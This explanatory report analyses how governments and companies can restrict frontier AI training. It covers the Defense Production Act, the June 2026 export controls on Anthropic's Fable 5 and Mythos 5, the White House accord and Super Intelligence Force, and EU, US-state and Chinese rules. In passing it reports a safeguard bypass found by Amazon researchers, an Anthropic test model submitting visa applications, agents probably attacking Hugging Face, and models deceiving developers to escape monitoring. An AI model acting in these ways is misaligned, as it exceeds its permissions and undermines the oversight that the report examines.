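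Under Title I, the president can require companies to fill the government's orders before other customers' orders. The Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers, but sooner. Federal agencies use this power regularly, and Anthropic's dispute was not about it. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Administrations used these broader powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have seldom had to rule on their limits.

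If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no one a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the government may have a slight advantage here because the allocation power is broad.

Retraining is harder to justify, because the government would be demanding a product that does not yet exist. The Act's text gives it some support, because the definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, which could describe training. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says agencies including the Department of Homeland Security already believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily produce.

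Baker himself doubts this, arguing that if Congress had wanted to give the government so much power, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court recently took a similar approach when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, refusing to read a vast power into an unclear law. The Act's regulations also let a company reject priority orders for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

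In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in New York refused to order it. That dispute is only partly comparable, because the FBI relied on an old law that lets courts fill procedural gaps, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. The government would therefore have a better case against an AI company, but a court might still be reluctant to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product. Anthropic could also argue that its choices about how Claude should behave are expression protected by the First Amendment, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether training counts as expression.

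On balance, Anthropic's argument against forced retraining is stronger than the government's argument for it, and a company ordered to pretrain a new model would have an even stronger case. Such an order would also be hard to enforce. Officials could make the company accept a contract, but they would need its researchers to stay and do good work. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that a threat to leave can be credible.

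The Act may be better suited to stopping a training run than to starting one. If the president can allocate facilities, he could in principle assign a company's data centres to defence work and leave too little computing power for training. Hegseth is not known to have suggested this, and it would probably end up in court. But rationing copper seems more like taking existing chips than like ordering a company to create a new model.

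Neither executives nor directors could safely ignore a formal order, because disobeying one is a crime. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief, which can arrive within days. He also observes that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, even if he would not win such a case. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026, so using it after that would require a further extension.

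### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5, which it gave only to a limited group.

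| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models worldwide within hours |
| 13–14 June | Anthropic sends senior technical staff to Washington |
| 18 June | Members of Congress ask the Commerce Department for its legal basis |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows about 100 approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
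| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access |

Lutnick's directive covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic, but did not require the company to cut off Americans. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not reliably tell which of its users were American. Its less powerful models stayed available.

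The government reversed course almost as quickly. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved Fable's return at that point, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic* (2026). Four days later Lutnick removed the controls on both models.

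### Who pressed for the order

The warning came partly from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic as well as a supplier and competitor. Amazon told the White House that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached capabilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict, according to Axios reporting cited by the law firm Steptoe. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials himself. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers also raised concerns.

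Amazon's role shows that a supplier can affect a model without cancelling a contract. Its researchers may simply have found a problem and reported it, as a responsible company should. But Amazon also had a commercial interest in a rival product, so officials had reason to check its claims carefully.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke to Amodei shortly before the order and told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* in The Executive Brief. The Executive Brief is a minor summary site, so the remark needs better confirmation. If the account is accurate, officials tried to persuade Anthropic before compelling it.

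The Commerce Department made the formal decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no review by other agencies had taken place and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The role of CAISI, which belongs to the same department, is less clear. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, but its account does not name CAISI. Even if CAISI's staff took part, another part of the department still restricted the model three days after its release.

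No published account describes a vote by Anthropic's board or any action by its trust. Directors would have had little time to deliberate on a Friday evening, and refusing to comply would have exposed the company to penalties under export law.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained only in conversation that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The government did not publish the letter at the time, so outsiders first heard the government's reasons from Anthropic, which opposed the order.

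Anthropic did not deny that someone had found a bypass, but it disputed how much this mattered. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known software weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The company argued that if the government recalled models on such evidence, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

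Anthropic conceded that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for any developer at present, and that somebody would eventually find a much broader bypass. It also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and set out in law, but it thought the June order did not meet those conditions.

Amazon's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, since Amazon describes access to restricted capabilities and Anthropic describes results available elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without the underlying tests. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic fixed a real problem, or that officials had overestimated it.

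Although a Democrat, Senator Mark Kelly said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". According to Steptoe, security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems.

### Why access inside the United States can count as an export

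Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. An engineer who learns how to make a controlled product can take that knowledge home without shipping anything. American rules therefore treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a Canadian employee in San Francisco receives controlled source code, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the code to Canada. The ordinary rules exempt permanent residents.

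Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials can use this second power quickly because they can do so by letter, without first writing a general rule. It is usually used to keep goods from the military and intelligence services of certain countries, so applying it to all foreigners greatly widened its use.

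Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model for national security reasons. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She writes that export law has long covered software and intangible technology, and that it exists to control products with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. If officials feared that foreigners could obtain dangerous hacking abilities, she argues, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

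Other lawyers doubt that using a model counts as receiving controlled technology, since the customer gets only answers while the weights stay in the company's data centre. Lawfare notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was inadequate.

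The government could argue that the models' answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain, for example, instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models without identifying any dangerous answers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, such answers did not yet exist, and the Commerce Department has previously said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the restrictions on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd", according to Steptoe.

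### Could export controls stop a training run?

The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so they could no longer use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even to help develop the next model. There is no public report of a training run stopping, and Lutnick named only two models, both of which Anthropic had already trained. But a similar letter about an unreleased model could interrupt its training without ordering the company to stop.

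Suppose a company has 60 people working on an RL run, and 25 of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence. The Commerce Department sends a letter requiring a licence before any of the 25 may see the model, its code or the methods used to train it. They lose access that evening. Some maintain the software, and others are on call to assess security alerts within half an hour. The other 35 may legally continue, but managers might decide that the training cannot run safely without the 25. The company could hire replacements or apply for licences, but either might take longer than the run.

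The government might have a stronger legal case for restricting foreign employees' access than it had for restricting access by Anthropic's customers. An employee who reads a model's source code and training methods receives the technology itself, which is much closer to an ordinary deemed export than asking a chatbot a question is. Most of the legal objections to the June order are about remote use and would not help a company whose foreign engineers handle the code directly.

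The Commerce Department would also have to show that the unfinished model or its code fell within one of its powers, and it might struggle to show that every foreign engineer was likely to pass secrets to a hostile military. A court might suspect that officials were using a rule about foreigners to impose a general licensing requirement on training, which Congress has never enacted. Trump's June order promised not to require licences for development, but that promise would not help the company because it does not change export law.

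The department would also have to know about the run. It learned of Fable's alleged weakness because other people could test the model, which they couldn't do with a model still being trained in private. Without a federal reporting duty, officials would need a voluntary disclosure, an informant or other intelligence. A company with few foreign staff could also comply with an order and keep training almost as before.

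The legal question therefore remains unsettled, and no court is known to have ruled on the June directive before Lutnick withdrew it. A legal challenge would start at a disadvantage, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for suing federal agencies. Companies could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. By complying and negotiating rather than waiting for a ruling, Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, while its lawsuit over the Pentagon's March designation was still unresolved in late November.

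## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the companies promise to monitor their own models and have their boards oversee the work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also attended the White House meeting, according to RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), but their companies did not sign.

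Despite its title, the accord covers the frontier models that companies train today. Trump signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

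### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four things:

1. Internal controls will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
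2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this, receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops and that the companies will take them whether or not a law requires it.

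The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but a company that ignored it would not break any statute. Laws against deception might cover some violations indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements about a company they own shares in. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would risk both kinds of action, but one that openly abandoned the accord would not be deceiving anyone.

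### What the accord asks of training

Unlike most earlier federal measures, the accord explicitly mentions training, in its first commitment. The voluntary framework from June counts its 30-day period from a planned release, whereas the accord's monitoring should already be running while a company trains a model. Monitoring during training suits RL runs, where the danger begins before release.

The accord could help prevent incidents like OpenAI's in September, when a training run continued despite an alert because the automatic stop failed. Under the accord, an internal team should have tested the automatic stop beforehand, an outside auditor should have checked its work, and directors should have received reports from both. One of them might have found the fault.

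None of the four commitments requires anyone's approval before a run starts. The internal team and the auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak monitoring system was working as designed. The accord also leaves open whether a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability during training is an issue the company must fix or only something its monitoring should record. If recording it is enough, a company could comply with the accord while its own monitors showed a model becoming steadily more dangerous.

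The board committee has the most room to go further. Its directors must make sure that the company fixes problems, and they could reasonably insist that managers stop a run until a problem is fixed. The accord does not expressly give the committee this right, so each board will have to decide whether to delegate it.

Business Standard points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. It also does not explain what makes an auditor or a director independent, which models count as frontier models, or whether anyone will publish the results. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the accord is written on behalf of companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will feel bound.

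### The dates set in December

The accord included no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set the first dates. The table combines two reports of the White House statement, one from CNA and the other Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes more of the passage about technical controls than CNA does.

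| Deadline | What the companies should have done | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired the external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor alignment | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

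The auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards they might be expected to apply. The December deadline for technical controls requires only a plan, so the controls themselves could come much later. The wording is weakest on the directors, although they are the only people in the scheme with legal authority over the chief executive.

Some of the companies can easily meet the January deadline because they already have safety committees. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the foundation rather than the company, so the company may have to explain why it counts as a committee of "the board". The White House published its statement before any of the four deadlines.

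### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) on social media on 4 October, five days after the signing. He gave it the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of Americans, according to the full post in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

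Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, chairs the SIF. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks as members. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who imposed the June controls on Anthropic, is not on that list, though it may be incomplete.

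The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the charter, relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force's role is to review and make recommendations. It is to study the risks of AI, examine how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest better ways to respond using agencies' existing powers. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's proper role. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027.

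At the same meeting, the SIF decided to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include training, but the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg.

### Incident reports and the warning to companies

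Two of the SIF's projects could affect companies before its report does. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the accord. Michael is building a reporting system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and similar problems.

In a message that Stan quotes, the four leaders have already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The message does not seem to have specified a penalty or a deadline for notification. According to Stan, the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

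Such a system could partly replace the federal reporting duty that lapsed in January 2025. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 took place in tests or training, so with prompt reports officials would sometimes learn about a run while it was still going on. But they would hear only about runs in which the company had noticed something go wrong. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face until it knew its own agents were probably involved. Companies would also have no reason to report training an extremely capable model if no incident occurred.

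Advance notice of the kind the 2023 order required would be more useful than the new system to officials who want to review a run before it begins. The new system is better suited to alerting them that a company has lost control of a model.

### Can the SIF stop a training run?

Nothing in Trump's announcement or the published accounts of the charter gives the SIF power to approve, delay or stop a training run. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have", including whether it would involve reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. He said this before the SIF adopted its charter, but the role's authority is still largely unclear from the reported terms.

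The SIF's members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue companies, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from defence work, as it did with Anthropic. Together, these officials could make a request to delay a run very hard to refuse, much as Lutnick's call to Sam Altman delayed GPT-5.6. A chief executive who refused would risk trouble with several agencies, and a court would have no order to review.

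The SIF is much less established than the National Security Council, which has coordinated American security policy since Congress created it in 1947. The council has core members named in statute, a permanent staff, and regular committees that settle disagreements between departments or take them to the president. Trump created the SIF with a post and could dissolve it the same way, and all four of its leaders have other full-time jobs in government.

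The National Security Council could not stop a training run either. It advises the president, and a department with the necessary legal power has to carry out his decisions. The SIF also has direct access to the president, so making it permanent would improve its expertise and institutional memory without giving the government any new power over companies.

A body that could block a training run would look more like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which the Treasury secretary chairs. The committee examines certain foreign purchases of American businesses and can demand conditions, and the president can prohibit a deal that threatens national security. The committee has this influence because Congress gave the president that power by law, and Congress has passed no such law for training runs.

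### Prosecutors and a chipmaker's board

When Trump first promised an AI task force in September, he said the government would look for "BAD" using "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", MeriTalk reports. The Justice Department has since created its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum dated 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead the task force, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

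The National Law Review lists the group's six functions. The group organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevents investigations from interfering with each other, recommends enforcement priorities, and serves as the main contact with the SIF. It also takes over the work of a task force created in January to challenge state AI laws. It will write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

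Prosecutors should notify the group, at its request, when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle. The memorandum does not appear to require the group's approval. The National Law Review expects the extra step to slow some investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law. They could investigate a company whose model had hacked into a hospital during training, and the prospect might make executives more careful, but they have no general power to forbid a risky run. Under their guidance, federal prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. If they came to treat the accord's controls as standard practice, a company without them might be more likely to face charges after an accident.

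The board of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for frontier training, has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The press release announcing it names Colette Kress as interim chief executive, the post Huang held when he signed the accord. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are its other members. They will meet at least once a quarter, sometimes without managers present, and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade.

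The company's national security and trade compliance teams will report directly to this committee, as well as to Kress on daily operations. The directors should therefore hear about problems without relying entirely on the chief executive. Many safety committees at AI developers lack that assurance. But this committee oversees Nvidia's compliance with export controls and its management of related risks, so its remit would cover a Chinese company trying to buy restricted chips through an intermediary, but probably not an American developer lawfully buying chips for a dangerous run. The press release does not mention a right to block individual sales. It also does not mention the safety of AI models, so Nvidia may need to widen the committee's remit or choose another committee to fulfil the accord.

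### Boards as inspectors

The accord and the SIF together combine regulation with self-regulation. The government brings the companies together, announces deadlines and asks them to report accidents. The companies' boards carry out the inspections and decide what to do when an inspection finds problems.

The accord's last two commitments closely resemble American law on audit committees in financial reporting. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires the outside auditor and receives its findings. But financial auditors must also follow common standards, a public oversight board inspects their work, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has none of these protections. It also does not require the board committee to choose the auditor, so managers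 could choose who audits them.

The quality of oversight will also vary between companies. At Meta and xAI, Zuckerberg and Musk signed the accord and can replace the directors who are supposed to enforce it. Since the accord does not require committees to report to the government, a company could keep a damning audit to itself unless it also involved an incident the SIF wanted reported.

The administration prefers this approach mainly because of speed. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks". Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he thinks the country must keep its lead over China. The vice president praised the idea of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White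 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The companies expect to have minimum standards four months after signing, and they can revise them as soon as a new kind of failure appears. Congress would probably take years to pass a law, and agencies would then need more time to write the rules. By then, companies might no longer be training the kinds of models the rules were written for.

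Officials also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy. The danger is real, because a licence that cost tens of millions of dollars would hardly trouble Google but might ruin a start-up. However, the accord invites six of the most powerful companies in the industry to write the standards themselves, with no public comment and no vote in Congress. That arrangement is at least as open to capture as an ordinary regulator would be, and it is safer for smaller developers only while the standards remain voluntary.

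The joint meetings also create a legal problem, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Companies may therefore be willing to discuss how to monitor a run but not whether to postpone one. Unlike a private understanding between developers, a law requiring all of them to wait would protect them from that charge.

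Warner accuses the administration of resisting "meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics can point out that the accord has no sanctions and that the auditors depend on the companies that pay them. An auditor who advised stopping a valuable run might not get the next contract. Public reports or auditors appointed by someone other than the company would reduce that pressure, but the accord requires neither.

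Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. He has a point about the audits, because even an auditor chosen by managers may notice things they missed. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a review that OpenAI allowed. Directors who receive such findings will be better informed than OpenAI's board was in 2023.

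But better information will not make the commitments last. Biden negotiated voluntary safety promises with mostly the same companies in 2023, and Anthropic's board agreed in February 2026 to loosen the company's pledge to pause training. A signatory that found the accord too burdensome could also lawfully leave it, and its directors would not need the government's permission.

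## Rules on training in the European Union, the American states and China

Since the US reporting rule lapsed in January 2025, the European Union has had the clearest legal requirement for companies to tell a government about a large training run. California, New York and Illinois regulate how developers manage risk, and China makes companies register AI services before offering them to the public. None of these governments is known to require a company to get permission before it trains a general-purpose model.

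### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is powerful enough to cause serious harm across the European market. Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, "without delay" and within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

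Companies reserve computing power well before a large run, so they can usually tell in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should estimate the total before pretraining starts and notify the Commission then if it will. They may use the calculation from the earlier worked example, whose 100,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days, at a cost of about $17 million. The company would know this before training began, so the two-week notice period would also start before training. But if managers settled on the plan only the day before training, a notice sent at the two-week limit would arrive when the 29-day run was almost half finished.

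The notice can be brief. It must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, with an error of up to 30% allowed, and explain the calculation. The Commission learns that a large run is coming, but not necessarily how the company will secure it. There is no waiting period. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it cannot rely on safeguards it plans to add. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties stay in place and the run can continue.

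Later reinforcement learning (RL) runs are less visible to the European Commission. Their computing power counts towards the total, but the Commission treats everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. Once a company has notified the Commission about a model, a new RL run on it does not clearly require another notice, even though RL is the riskier stage.

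### What the Commission can order

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, more than eight times the cost of the example run.

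Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office can also examine a model directly, either to investigate systemic risks or when a company's answers are not enough to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including source code.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a company to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also require the company to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, but the article does not list stopping a training run.

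The Commission might still be able to stop a training run indirectly. If a model was already on the market and an evaluation had found it dangerous, officials could argue that halting further reinforcement learning on it was necessary to reduce the risk. During talks with the AI Office, a company could also offer to pause training, and the Commission could make that promise binding. The Commission is not known to have tried either approach.

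Most leading Western developers have also signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to write a safety framework that sets limits on acceptable risk and schedules lighter tests during training. Developers should continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. The code is therefore one of the few European texts that cover the decision to keep training, but it leaves the judgment to the company. A full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market.

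The code's deadlines are also long compared with a training run. After notifying the Commission, a developer has four weeks to confirm the framework and another five business days to send it to the AI Office. If a company without an existing framework used every day allowed, the AI Office would receive the document about seven weeks after the company knew it would cross the threshold, and almost three weeks after the example run could have ended.

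The framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with development. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, so European officials may know more than the public about the White House's role in American companies' decisions.

### Does the Act apply before release?

The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and expects developers to manage systemic risk from that point. Some lawyers would question whether it has any authority over training, because Article 2 of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model is on the market or in service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the article, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the exclusion.

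Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all of pretraining and later training or only some of it, but a summary by his employer, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, places both stages outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission has the better argument on notification, because a duty to report that a model "will" cross the threshold would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exclusion is a bigger obstacle to an order halting a run. In practice, the Act probably influences training mainly by requiring developers that want European customers to show at launch that they managed the risks during training. It puts much less pressure on a developer that never offers its model in Europe.

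It is also unsettled whether the Act covers systems that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that it can apply when a company's own staff use a system in Europe, even if no customer ever does. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. He interprets this exemption using a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory experiments more leniently than work on a product. On this reading, the exemption would probably cover a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but probably not one that helps to train a better commercial successor. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science, such as CERN's particle collider, is enormous.

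### Why the Commission is not a security body

The EU's AI Act leaves national security to the 27 member states. It also excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company supplies them. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a model sold to both an army and the public, and it applies to a military system once someone adapts it for civilian work.

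The boundary is hard to draw in practice because it depends on separating national security from ordinary public security, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out. Police work, for example, falls under public security, but some counterterrorism work could belong to either.

The exclusion also means that the Commission cannot act as Europe's counterpart to the Pentagon or the US National Security Agency. If French or German intelligence officials feared that a training run endangered their country, they would have to rely on powers in national law, which the AI Act neither adds to nor removes.

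### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and make sure staff follow the rules. The law does not specify who must approve a training run, so a company could give the decision to its board, its chief executive or a research manager.

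California's law is more specific about internal use. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The summaries give the state some information about models that have not been released to customers, but a summary may arrive after staff have been using a model for weeks.

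Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve actual harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That could happen during an RL run, so the state might learn about a run while it was still under way. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, less than 1% of the cost of the example run.

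New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would still have allowed them to train it.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws but relies more on outside audits. An independent auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework. But if the framework allows a risky run, the company could start it and still pass the audit. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a state official's approval before training.

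### What is documented in China

China's published rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public are exempt, so the rules let them train and use a model internally without registering it.

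Registration still gives the regulator influence over what goes into training. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers are to sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, including political material the state forbids. A company that plans to register a chatbot has to choose its data accordingly. The standard does not give the regulator the power to decide whether a training run takes place.

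The Chinese state has intervened more directly in chip purchases. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had conditionally allowed DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200. A company that cannot get enough chips may have to shrink or postpone a training run.

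There is also evidence that the Chinese government exerts control over AI companies' staff and deals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Restrictions like these make it harder for a team to move abroad after a dispute with the government, in the way that OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft during their dispute with the board in 2023.

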